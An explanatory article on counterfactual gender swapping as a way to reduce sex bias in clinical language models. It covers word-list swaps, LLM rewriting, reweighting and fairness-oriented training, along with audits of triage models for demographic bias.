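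The list also misses abbreviations such as "G3P2" and "TAH" (total abdominal hysterectomy), drugs such as Flomax, and rare conditions such as Turner syndrome, which affects only girls and women. Another sample case describes a woman with "invasive ductal carcinoma", the most common breast cancer, without using the word "breast". The list catches her case only because she has had a lumpectomy. It would have missed a note written before the operation, and the swap would have turned her into a man with breast cancer.

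Adding words to the list makes the filter exclude too much. The list already includes "cervical", "period" and "maternal", so a plain keyword search would also exclude text about a man with a cervical (neck) fracture, anyone in pain for a period of weeks, and anyone with a diabetic maternal grandfather.

Hospitals also record diagnoses and procedures as standard codes. A program could exclude notes by code instead, which would avoid problems with spelling and abbreviations. But the codes for a hospital stay mostly describe that stay, so Ms Hale's hysterectomy twelve years earlier might appear only in the text.

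Exclusion also leaves some patients' notes unswapped. Suppose 150 women's notes and 50 men's notes contain the word "anxious", and the list flags 60 of the women's and 10 of the men's. CDA adds a swapped copy of each of the other 130 notes, giving 130 about each sex. If the flagged notes stay in the training set as they are, "anxious" appears in 190 notes about women and 140 about men. The women's share falls from 75% to 58%, and all of the remaining imbalance comes from patients with sex-linked conditions. Dropping the flagged notes would restore the balance, but the model would then never train on a note about pregnancy or prostate cancer.

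### Exempting pairs that should get different answers

A developer can also keep every note and relax the demand for equal answers where the answers ought to differ. Garg and colleagues tried this for asymmetric pairs such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Instead of adding labelled copies, they added a penalty to the training error, called counterfactual logit pairing:

$$\sum_{x} J(f(x), y) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,|g(x) - g(x')|$$

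Here $J$ is the ordinary error, $x'$ is a randomly chosen swapped version of $x$, and $g$ is the logit, the raw score that the model converts into the probability $f$. The

 number $\lambda$ sets how strong the penalty is. The baseline model's scores of 98% for "Some people are gay" and 2% for "Some people are straight" correspond to logits of about 3.9 and −3.9, so this pair would add 7.8 to the second sum. The swapped text needs no label of its own, and a developer can leave any pair out of the sum.

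Someone still has to decide which pairs to leave out. Garg and colleagues reasoned that asymmetric pairs are more common among toxic comments, because an insult aimed at one group often stops being an insult when the group changes. So they trained one version with the penalty applied only to non-toxic comments. The table gives the average difference in predicted toxicity between a comment and its swapped versions.

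| Training | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments, identity words not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.091 |
| CDA | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.087 |
| Penalty on all comments ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.084 |
| Penalty on non-toxic comments only ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.095 |

The penalty worked far better than CDA on the words it covered, but it hardly worked on new ones. Exempting toxic comments from the penalty failed, because the difference on them still fell from 0.241 to 0.029.

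This happened because the model had learned that identity words were interchangeable and couldn't un-learn this for the exempted comments. The average similarity between the embeddings of two identity words, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, was 0.25 in the baseline model. It rose to 0.87 with a stronger penalty ($\lambda = 5$) and still reached 0.81 with the exemption. Overall accuracy barely changed. Garg and colleagues looked at 83 comments that the baseline classified correctly and the strongly penalised model did not, and judged that 27 had asymmetric counterparts.

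The equivalent in a medical model would be to exempt kidney notes and penalise the rest. If "he" and "she" became interchangeable everywhere else, the model might lose the ability to interpret a creatinine result by sex. Garg's classifiers were small networks from 2018. A modern model represents each word according to its context, so it might keep the exempted cases separate. Exempting by label wouldn't work in any case, because notes with either label can become wrong when swapped, such as a woman's note labelled "kidney disease" or a healthy man's note labelled "no kidney disease".

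### Having a language model rewrite the whole note

A large language model can process the whole note at once, so it should avoid mistakes such as turning mitral stenosis into mitral regurgitation. Gourabathina and colleagues made their swaps with GPT-4o. They instructed it to change pronouns, nouns such as "wife", and shorthand such as "28F", and to keep all other medical content exactly as written.

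Given Ms Hale's note, a model that followed this prompt would change "60F" to "60M", which the word list missed. It would leave in "G3P2", the hysterectomy and the creatinine of 1.2, because they are medical content. It would also change her mother's heart attack at 60 into her father's, which removes the family history of early heart disease. A better model would preserve the contradictions more reliably because it would follow the instruction more closely.

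The instruction makes sense for a test, because if the rewriter also adjusted the creatinine, nobody could tell whether a model had reacted to the patient's gender or to the blood result. Training data needs a patient who could exist, so there the prompt would have to allow medical changes. The rewriter could then make Mr Hale's record consistent by keeping his creatinine at 1.2 and dropping the diagnosis, or by raising it to 1.5 and keeping the diagnosis. The hysterectomy has no male equivalent, so the rewriter would have to delete it or invent something. Invented details are hard to spot, as the "Master of Nursing" in Tokpo and Calders' biographies showed. A filter like Context-CDA's wouldn't find them, since it discards text likely to confuse a small model, and "he had breast cancer at 52" is clear.

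#### What the benchmark found

*Sense and Sensitivity* contains 1,954 cases. GPT-4o made versions with gender swapped, with gender removed and, for cases written by patients, with a more colourful or more uncertain tone. Five models released in 2024 and 2025 answered three yes-or-no questions about each version: whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. Ten physicians answered the same questions for 671 of the cases. Three physicians judged each version, and none saw two versions of the same case. The physicians' majority answer for the original version counted as correct.

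A swap can change the right answer, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. For gender swaps, this removed about 10% of cases for the question about seeing a clinician and 23% for the one about managing at home. In some of the removed cases, the majority answer probably changed because different physicians answered. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on whether the patient needed to see a clinician.

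| | Gender swapped | Gender removed | Colourful tone | Uncertain tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o | −3.0 | −3.4 | −8.1 | −9.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.0 | −0.8 | −3.3 | −3.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | +1.4 | −5.5 | +0.6 | +2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −13.8 | −15.9 | −15.7 | −19.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −23.1 | −23.7 | −21.4 | −21.8 |

The physicians look steady here partly because the selection removed the cases where their majority answer changed. Across all cases, their accuracy on this question fell from 94.0% to 91.7% after the gender swap, while GPT-4o's fell from 96.4% to 89.6%.

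In the DeepSeek row, all four edits lower the model's performance by almost the same amount, although two of them have nothing to do with gender. Something the edited versions share, perhaps GPT-4o's rewriting itself, could explain much of the drop. The benchmark has no control in which GPT-4o rewrites a case without changing its gender or tone, so the figures can't separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of each edit. Anyone who trains a model on rewritten notes faces the same uncertainty about what else the rewriter changed.

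#### Clinician review

Physicians could check each rewritten note before it enters the training set. The physicians in the benchmark answered questions about the patients, which is different from judging whether a swapped patient could exist. Gourabathina and colleagues caution that an unchanged yes-or-no answer doesn't make two versions clinically equivalent.

Their pay rates were $200 an hour for physicians in the United States and $125 elsewhere. If checking a note takes two minutes, one US physician would need 12 hours to check the 360 notes on which Sogancioglu and colleagues trained their depression models, at a cost of $2,400. Checking the two million notes in MIMIC-III would take about 67,000 hours and cost over $13 million.

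Review is therefore feasible for a small labelled dataset but not for a pretraining corpus. Even in a small dataset, reviewers would probably miss the problem with the creatinine value, though a program that recalculates the eGFR for the new sex would catch it. Neither check would reveal that the dataset now has too many men with breast cancer.

### Changing the writer instead of the patient

Another way to avoid unrealistic swaps is to leave the patient's sex unchanged and vary something that can't make the note medically false. In *Causal-structure Driven Augmentations for Text OOD Generalization* (2023), Feder, Wald and colleagues asked how a note would read if a different caregiver had written it. ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data.) Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain doctors, so a model can learn to recognise a doctor's style instead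 of the disease, and then fail at another hospital where other people write the notes.

Simply imitating a doctor's style goes wrong. If one doctor mostly treats high blood pressure and always records it, an imitator may add a blood pressure reading to a patient who never had one taken. Feder and colleagues therefore compare patients with similar drugs and test results. Take patient $i$, whose doctor wrote both the last progress note and the discharge summary. Find a similar patient $j$ who started with the same doctor but whose discharge summary came from doctor $c$. The estimate of patient $i$'s summary as $c$ would have written it is

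$$\hat{x}_i(c) = x_{i,\text{pre}} + (x_j - x_{j,\text{pre}})$$

where each $x$ is a note's embedding and "pre" marks the progress note. The method takes the change between patient $j$'s two notes and adds it to patient $i$'s progress note. Economists call this difference-in-differences.

It depends on two assumptions. Among patients with the same recorded data, the choice of doctor must be unrelated to anything else that would affect the note. And similar patients' notes must change in the same way under the same doctor. Neither assumption is easy to check. For example, a doctor might take over a case for a reason nobody recorded.

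Feder and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-III and tested them on collections that they treat as coming from other hospitals. For finding medical conditions in the notes, the method raised precision (the share of reported conditions that were correct) by more than 7 percentage points and recall (the share of real conditions found) by more than 8. It also did best at dividing notes into sections, and it raised the F1 score for finding personal details left in anonymised notes from 66.9 to 71.9. The method helped little or not at all on new notes from MIMIC-III itself, which is expected if it removes a shortcut that works only there.

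#### When a language model does the restyling

A second version of the method has a language model rewrite the text in the style of matched examples. On restaurant reviews where mentions of food were misleadingly correlated with good ratings, GPT-4's rewrites raised accuracy from 64% to 75%. Rewrites made without matching lowered it to 62%.

Feder and colleagues show an invented discharge summary and GPT-4's rewrite of it in another doctor's style. The original describes a 58-year-old man with a history of hypertension. The rewrite calls him middle-aged and leaves out the hypertension, the chest X-ray findings and the repeat X-ray planned for a week later. If the label were "hypertension present", the rewritten text would no longer support it.

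So restyling can also make a label wrong, but only if the rewriting introduces a mistake. A perfect restyling doesn't change the patient's disease, because the disease doesn't normally depend on who writes the note. (The writer can affect what gets recorded, since a doctor who never measures blood pressure won't find hypertension.) When the swapped attribute is sex, even a perfect rewrite may need a new label, because sex affects the disease as well as the text. The theory behind the method rules out attributes that affect the label.

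Restyling isn't a general remedy for gender bias, though it might help where the bias arises because different clinicians write about different patients, as with the boys in Cincinnati, whose notes came more often from specialists. Feder and colleagues did not measure the gap between men and women.

#### Flawed copies and reweighting

They also worked out what flawed copies cost. Let $R$ be a model's error rate when caregiver and disease are unrelated, and $\hat{R}$ its error rate on the augmented training set of $N$ notes. With probability $1 - \delta$,

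$$R \;\le\; \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} d_c + e$$

where $K$ is the number of caregivers, $d_c$ is the distance between the generated notes and those that caregiver $c$ would really have written, and $e$ is a further cost that disappears when the generated notes are perfect. More notes shrink the square root but do nothing for the last two terms. Swapping the sex in a million more notes wouldn't help either, if every swap makes the same mistake about creatinine.

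The alternative in their comparison, reweighting, creates no text and so can't create impossible text. It counts each real note with the weight

$$w = \frac{P(y)\,P(c)}{P(y, c)}$$

which is high for rare combinations of label $y$ and attribute $c$. With sex as the attribute, each of the 10 women (out of 60) with alcohol abuse in Sogancioglu and colleagues' training notes gets a weight of 2.25, and each of the 50 men (out of 100) gets 0.75. They count as 22.5 women and 37.5 men, which gives both sexes the same rate as CDA did.

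Reweighting doesn't create impossible notes, such as one about a pregnant son, but it still equalises rates that really differ, such as those of breast cancer in men and women. It also gives a few notes a lot of weight. Feder and colleagues found in simulations that when the attribute and the label were closely linked and data was scarce, even fairly poor counterfactual copies worked better than reweighting. With enough data, reweighting did better than the worst copies.

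### Swapping gender inside the model

The most elaborate remedy changes the numbers by which a model represents a text, so it needs no list of words or rules. But it is hard to know what has changed. Romanus, Jordan and Shetty (2025), in *Quantifying Symptom Causality in Clinical Decision Making*, trained a BERT model to "forget" whether a patient had chest pain, then looked at how its diagnoses shifted. If the forgetting had worked, the error of the part of the model that detects chest pain should have risen. Instead, it fell from 0.627 to 0.53, which suggests that the information was still there.

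Turning the altered numbers back into words lets a person inspect them. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, did this with short online biographies. An encoder turns the text $s$ into a vector, a function $f$ changes the gender in that vector, and a second model decodes the result:

$$s' = \text{enc}^{-1}\big(f(\text{enc}(s))\big)$$

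The decoder generates a text, encodes it, compares the new vector with the target and revises the text, repeating this 20 times. For $f$, the researchers tried three methods. LEACE erases gender from the vectors so that no linear classifier can recover it. MiMiC shifts the vectors of men's biographies so that their mean and variance match those of women's, or the reverse. MiMiC+ moves them further in the same direction.

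The MiMiC swaps mostly worked. Human readers took 82% of the women's biographies to be about men after the swap, up from 3% before it, and 86% of the men's to be about women, up from 10%. Erasure with LEACE did not produce neutral text, since readers then took 66% of the women's biographies to be about men.

Avitan and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict each person's profession and measured the typical gap between women's and men's true positive rates.

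| Training biographies | Accuracy | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.4% | 14.3 |
| Gender words removed | 85.3% | 11.2 |
| Original plus LEACE versions | 86.6% | 13.0 |
| Original plus MiMiC versions | 86.1% | 12.1 |
| Original plus MiMiC+ versions | 85.8% | 10.6 |

This is better than the result Webster and colleagues got on biographies, where CDA with a word list made no improvement. But only MiMiC+ beat the much simpler step of removing gender words, and by less than a point. About three-quarters of the original gap remained.

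The decoded texts also change details other than gender. One woman had an undergraduate degree from Emory and a law degree from Houston, and her male version had an undergraduate degree from Houston and a law degree from Emory. A Florida lawyer called Barry Wax became a Ms Barry who handles child custody. Male doctors often lost the title "Dr." and became "Ms". Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder sometimes alters numbers and places even when gender is left unchanged.

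The method is attractive for patient notes because it could change proxies and anatomy along with the pronouns. MiMiC moves a man's text towards the typical woman's text, so a note about prostate cancer might become one about a disease that women get. That would remove the contradiction but probably make the label wrong. It might also add whatever doctors habitually write about women. The biographies in the study were at most 64 tokens long, much shorter than an ordinary hospital note, and none of them was medical. If a decoded note gave Mr Hale a creatinine of 1.5, that would be the right value for a man with Ms Hale's kidneys, but nobody could tell from the text whether the method had adjusted the number for his sex or failed to copy 1.2.

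## Do swapped pairs help with today's large language models in medicine?

Filters, rewriters and decoders are all meant to improve the training text, but researchers studying large language models more often swap attributes in the questions they give a finished model. They ask two versions of a question that differ only in the swapped attribute and check whether the answer changes. A few researchers also train on such pairs, usually by swapping prompts in a late round of training rather than making a swapped copy of a whole corpus.

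Swapped pairs are easier to use for testing a model than for training one. A tester can drop every doubtful pair and lose only some coverage, but a trained model still answers questions about all patients, including the kinds that the researchers left out. A pair can also expose a bias without helping to remove it. Good results from testing with swapped pairs therefore don't show that training on them works, and there is much less published evidence on training.

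### Emergency triage in matched pairs

For *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews took emergency visits to a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019 and had five models rate how urgent each one was. The models used the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (the patient needs resuscitation) to level 5 (the visit isn't urgent). Each case is a short summary giving the patient's name, age, gender, main complaint, vital signs, history and medicines. The hospital's records contain no names, so the researchers invented first names to fit each patient's race and gender. The swap changes only the name and the gender word.

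They removed sex-linked cases in two steps. First they excluded 4,577 obstetric visits from the records. Then, of the 9,368 cases they sampled, they made no swapped copy of the 22 with complaints about pregnancy or about the testicles, ovaries, prostate or cervix, which left 9,346 pairs. The exclusions depend on the complaint, but the summaries also list medicines, so a woman with a broken wrist who takes a contraceptive pill would become a man who takes one.

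| Model | Flip rate | Flips against women for each flip against men | Net share of pairs against women | Flip rate with name, age and gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4% | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8% | 63.5% |

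A flip "against women" means the model rated the female version as less urgent. DeepSeek and Gemini did this significantly more often than the reverse. GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral flipped about equally often in each direction, and Nemotron flipped slightly more often against men.

The net share combines the first two columns. If $F$ is the flip rate and $\rho$ the ratio of flips against women to flips against men, it is

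$$F \times \frac{\rho - 1}{\rho + 1}$$

For DeepSeek, that gives 12.0% × 1.15 / 3.15, or about 4.4% of all pairs. Nemotron's flip rate is almost four times Gemini's, but their net effects are about the same size and in opposite directions.

In an earlier study of more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux, a model rated female versions as less severe about 2.1% more often. Young and Matthews's net shares are of similar size. They describe their results as substantially larger, but they compare the Bordeaux percentage with their ratios, and the net shares are a fairer comparison.

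#### How much of the flipping is noise

The last column of the table comes from a "blind" prompt, which removes the name, age and gender and changes the remaining pronouns to "they". The two members of a pair differed only in these details, so after blinding they should be identical. If a model still rates them differently, the difference is due to inconsistency rather than bias.

Blinding makes the two texts identical, so Gemini's drop from 11.7% to 0.5% doesn't show that blinding makes it treat real women and men more alike. The remaining 0.5% means that Gemini nearly always gives the same answer to the same text, so most of its original flips were real reactions to the name or the gender. Young and Matthews also found this consistency in a separate check, where Gemini rated 500 cases twice and only two of the 499 usable pairs of ratings differed.

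The researchers didn't repeat that check with the other four models. DeepSeek's flip rate hardly changed after blinding, which suggests that most of its flips were noise, even though all five models ran on settings meant to make their answers repeatable. The researchers concluded that every model's flip rate was too high to be chance, because each exceeded the 5% threshold they had set in advance. The blinded results undermine that conclusion for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron.

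Noise can't explain the direction of DeepSeek's flips, however. Random flips should go against women and men equally often, and DeepSeek's did after blinding, with a ratio of 1.00. With the name and gender visible, the ratio was 2.15. DeepSeek's bias therefore looks real, but the flip rate is a poor measure of its size.

Another experiment changed one thing at a time. Replacing a name with another from the same gender and racial group, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", flipped 9.9% of DeepSeek's ratings, equally in both directions. Changing only the gender words flipped 11.0%, with a ratio of 1.57 between the two directions. The two rates are almost the same, and only the ratio shows that the gender change matters.

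Gemini's results are harder to interpret. Changing only the name flipped 18.5% of its ratings and changing only the gender words flipped 19.2%, but changing both flipped 11.7%. Young and Matthews suggest that the model is more stable when name and gender match. Another possible explanation is a change of hosting service. They ran Gemini's main test on one service and the partial swaps on another and, judging by their counts, apparently never reran the original cases on the second. If so, the two higher rates include any difference between the services. DeepSeek ran on the same service throughout and shows no such pattern.

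They also concluded that the patient's age accounts for part of DeepSeek's bias, because the ratio was 1.25 when they removed the name and gender but kept the age, and 1.00 when they removed the age as well. Age may matter, but these ratios don't establish that because they come from different comparisons. The 1.25 compares a blinded text with the original, which still gives the patient's gender, while the 1.00 compares two blinded texts.

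#### Instructions to be fair or to reason

Telling a model to ignore demographics had mixed effects. When the prompt asked for ratings based only on clinical severity, Gemini's ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10 and its accuracy didn't fall. But Mistral's flip rate rose from 12.7% to 34.3%, and GPT-4.1-Nano's from 9.9% to 38.1%. Bhansali (2025) tested simple prompts against socioeconomic bias in clinical recommendations and likewise found that the effects varied by model and that some disparities remained.

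Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced all five models' agreement with the hospital's own ratings and sharply raised the flip rate for four of them. Gemini's flip rate stayed at 11.6%, but only because it now put 93% of patients at the most urgent level.

None of the five models was accurate enough to replace a nurse. Gemini did best, matching the hospital's rating in 44.3% of cases, but it assigned only 1.6% of patients to level 1, where 16.8% belonged. The summaries also leave out much of what a triage nurse can see, such as whether the patient can walk.

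#### Well calibrated but still biased

DeepSeek was biased against women in matched pairs, but it was one of the two best-calibrated models by gender. At every urgency level, admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

An example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model rates the male versions of 2,000 cases, putting 1,000 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. The hospital admitted 60% of the level 2 patients and 40% of the level 3 patients. When the model rates the female versions, it moves 88 borderline cases from level 2 down to level 3 and changes nothing else. The hospital admitted half of those 88 patients.

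| | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Male versions | 600 of 1,000 admitted (60.0%) | 400 of 1,000 admitted (40.0%) |
| Female versions | 556 of 912 admitted (61.0%) | 444 of 1,088 admitted (40.8%) |

Every flip goes against women, and the net share is 4.4%, the same as DeepSeek's. But the admission rates differ by no more than one percentage point, because the 88 cases are a small part of each level and fall between the two averages. Calibration measures what a rating means for the patients who receive it, so it can easily miss a small group of women who should have received a different rating. A hospital that audited only calibration would probably pass DeepSeek.

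The opposite can happen too: the cancer model that gave both sexes a 4.8% risk never flipped but was badly calibrated.

#### Chest pain

The bias was strongest for chest pain. DeepSeek rated the female version as less urgent in 91 pairs and the male version in 10. Gemini rated the female version as less urgent almost five times as often as the male version.

Men have more heart attacks than women, so a model might be using a real difference in risk. Gemini's results by age count against that explanation. Across all complaints, its ratio rose from 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44 to 2.13 for those aged 65 and over, whereas the difference in heart attack risk between the sexes narrows in old age. A breakdown by age for chest pain alone would be a better test, but Young and Matthews didn't publish one.

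Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* that the triage guidelines for the severity index have no separate rules for different demographic groups. They therefore assume that the rating should not depend on sex or race, but accept that a patient's sex might sometimes justify a different decision.

#### Using both versions at the bedside

Young and Matthews also suggest using the pairs after a hospital has installed a model. The model would rate both versions of each patient's record, and the hospital would take the more common rating. With only two ratings, any disagreement is a tie, so the hospital would need another rule, such as choosing the more urgent rating. Apart from noise, the result would then be the same whichever sex the record gave. However, rating each patient twice would double the cost of running the model, and where sex matters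 medically, one of the two ratings would be based on the wrong sex.

### Other tests and other directions

Lee and colleagues used records from the same hospital but found bias in the opposite direction. They gave each of 190 patients 12 profiles, combining two sexes with six racial groups, which made 2,280 cases. Seven models released in 2024 and early 2025 then rated how urgent each case was. The patient's sex made a significant difference in three models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet), all of which rated women as more urgent than men on average.

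Race made a significant difference in five of the seven models. The widest gap was in GPT-4o mini, which gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and white men 3.05 (lower is more urgent). Lee and colleagues write that every model rated white men least urgent, but their figures show this for only three, including one where white men tied with Asian men. They also report bias in every model, although Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant differences.

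They found that step-by-step reasoning helped, the opposite of the EQUITRIAGE result. In GPT-4o mini, the gap between the most and least favoured profiles shrank from 0.66 of a level to 0.23. In Claude 3 Sonnet, all the significant differences disappeared. GPT-4o was an exception, with differences between combinations of sex and race that became significant only with step-by-step reasoning.

The different measures could explain part of the conflict. Lee and colleagues compared average ratings, in which flips in opposite directions cancel out, while a flip rate counts them all. But this can't explain all of it, because DeepSeek's net share against women also rose with step-by-step reasoning in EQUITRIAGE, from 4.4% to about 8.6%. The two teams also used different models and instructions, and either could matter. It is unsafe to assume that reasoning makes triage fairer or less fair without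 testing the particular model and prompt.

#### More care for some labels

In 2025, Omar, Soffer and colleagues published a much larger test in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different social and demographic labels, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes.

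It isn't obvious which of these patients the models treated worse. An extra scan may help a wealthy patient or merely expose them to radiation, and an unnecessary invasive procedure harms the patient who gets it. A matched pair shows that two answers differ, but researchers need another standard to find out which one is wrong, such as a clinician's judgement or what later happened to the patient.

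#### Summaries of care records

Ratings are easy to compare, but many health services use language models to write summaries, where bias can be harder to see. Rickman used Llama 3 to make the swapped care records. Llama 3 first copied out each original with its typing errors corrected, so that both versions had been through the same model. Rickman then discarded any pair whose sentence and word counts didn't match, ignoring gender words.

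Google's Gemma summarised the two versions differently in many small ways. Across summaries of six lengths, it used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men. "Complex", as in "a complex medical history", appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Gemma seldom invented anything, but it left more out of the women's summaries.

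A tool that scores the tone of a text would have been misleading here. Gemma's summaries for women were more positive than those for men, largely because they contained less about illness. Rickman also rejected one such tool because it gave significantly different scores to the male and female versions of the original records.

Llama 3 showed no significant differences on any of the measures. That is encouraging, but Llama 3 had also written the text it was summarising, and it may handle its own phrasing more consistently than a social worker's. The records were also short, at most 500 words, partly because longer ones are more likely to contain details that stop making sense when the person's gender is changed.

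#### Keeping up with new models

Tests like these are soon out of date. The study by Lee and colleagues came out in June 2026, but its newest model dated from early 2025. EQUITRIAGE used somewhat newer models, but none with built-in reasoning. Other recent audits apply the method to a single health problem. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) used 100 invented emergency cases, and *Same child, different risk* examines how models explain obesity in children.

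Results vary so much between models that an audit of one is weak evidence about another, even from the same company. In Lee and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini rated women as significantly more urgent than men, while GPT-4o did not. A hospital would have to test the exact model and prompt it planned to use, and test again after each update.

### Training on matched prompts

*Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, a 2024 paper by Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti, covers training as well as testing. The researchers first tested four models with seven to nine billion parameters, two general and two adapted to medicine. They chose questions about pain relief, referrals, scans and triage whose answers should not depend on the patient's race or gender, then varied those details.

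The medical models, OpenBioLLM and Meditron, did worse than the general models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, in almost every task. On six of ten questions about whether a patient needed advanced imaging, OpenBioLLM's probability of answering "yes" differed by more than 15 percentage points between demographic groups, and on one it differed by 35. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 each exceeded 15 points on two questions. Meditron's answers hardly varied between groups on imaging but varied the most of any model's on pain relief. Further training on medical text evidently doesn't remove this kind of bias, and may add to it.

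To reduce the bias, the researchers trained the models on pairs of answers. A "teacher" model first answers a medical question that contains no demographic details. A program then picks a race, ethnicity or gender at random from a list, so that the teacher's own bias can't affect the choice, and the teacher adds it to the question. The model in training, or "student", answers the new version twice. Another program measures which answer is closer in meaning to the teacher's original answer. That answer is the winner, $y_w$, and the other is the loser, $y_l$.

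Training then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question with the demographic details, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the student gives to answer $y$, and $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The error is small when the winner's average log probability per token, multiplied by $\beta$, exceeds the loser's by more than the margin $\gamma$. Over many questions, the student should learn to answer as if the demographic details weren't there.

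This avoids swapped notes, but the teacher's answer has the same role as the label that CDA copies. If the question is about Ms Hale's creatinine, the teacher has to answer without knowing the patient's sex, and the student learns to give that answer for both sexes. Poulain and colleagues recognize this problem and say that developers must check each question for justified differences and, for example, leave men out of questions about complications of pregnancy.

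They report that the training significantly reduced the bias. However, as in many tests of CDA, they measured bias with the same kind of edit they used in training, so the test doesn't measure how the models would treat patients whose notes differ in more than a label.

### Comparing answers under the same prompt

Demir and colleagues, a team mostly at Meta, object to using a neutral question, one without demographic details, as the standard. Such a question may not exist, or the model may answer it badly. Requiring the model to stay close to the neutral answer also penalizes harmless changes, such as using the right pronoun. Their method directly compares the answers to the two questions in a pair, and only for pairs that should get the same answer.

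#### Three kinds of pair

They built 2,582 pairs of prompts from four public collections, including HealthBench, a set of health conversations. In each pair, the prompts differ only in whether a person is Black or white, or female or male. Every pair has one of three labels:

| Label | What a good answer does | Example | All pairs | Pairs from HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Gives both people the same advice, in the same tone | Cooking instructions | 1,737 | 881 |
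| Dependent | Uses the demographic detail | Notable female or male filmmakers | 379 | 87 |
| Agnostic | Either approach is acceptable | Advice before a blind date | 466 | 176 |

A pair counts as dependent if, for instance, one version is impossible or the swapped detail changes a medical risk. The pair about Ms Hale's creatinine should therefore be labelled dependent, and a pair about a sprained ankle should be labelled invariant. These labels show whether the old answer still fits the new text, which CDA does not check.

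The language model Kimi K2.5 wrote the pairs, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled them using rules that the team had developed with experts. The rules treat positively worded requests as invariant by default. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that people could reasonably dispute some of the labels.

#### How ordinary training adds bias

The team started with Qwen3-4B, a small general model with four billion parameters, and first trained it on 10,000 conversations that never mention a person. The resulting model treated groups almost identically but wasn't very helpful.

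They then made the model more helpful with reinforcement learning, a standard late stage of training. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and a second model, called the reward model, scores them. Training then makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. The model became more helpful, but the differences between groups also grew. Its answers to yes-or-no questions about decisions such as loans became less equal, and its open-ended answers got worse on all four measures: substance, tone, assumptions about the person's abilities, and unwanted remarks about race or gender.

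The reward model was partly responsible. Demir and colleagues took answers that contained no gender words and had the model score each one twice, as a reply to the man's prompt and as a reply to the woman's. The same answer scored higher under the man's prompt in 73.8% of comparisons, by 0.24 points on average. Race had a similar effect, with higher scores under the white person's prompt in 69.0% of comparisons.

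That flat preference does no harm in this kind of training, which compares answers only with others to the same prompt, so adding 0.24 points to every answer to the man's prompt doesn't change their order. But even without gender words as cues, the reward model also gave a bonus of about 0.15 points to answers that suited the group in the prompt. Answers that the language model had written for the man gained 0.38 points under his prompt, while those it had written for the woman gained only 0.09. Reinforcement learning therefore teaches the language model to write different answers for men and women, even when neither the developers nor the users want that.

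#### The method, step by step

The method that worked best, Transformed Reward Expectation Matching, compares what the model writes for a woman with what it writes for a man by scoring both sets of answers as if they were for the same person.

1. The model writes 16 answers to the woman's prompt and 16 to the man's.
2. A word-list program swaps the gender words in a copy of each answer, so that the man's answers now refer to a woman and the woman's to a man.
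3. The reward model scores the woman's answers and the reworded man's answers, all under the woman's prompt. The difference between the two averages is the first gap.
4. The reward model does the same under the man's prompt, which gives the second gap.
5. Training adjusts the reward for each answer so as to shrink both gaps, while still favouring better answers.

In symbols, if $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts, $y$ and $y'$ the answers to them, $r$ the reward and $\tau$ the word swap, the method reduces

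$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\Big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\Big)^2$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the model's answers.

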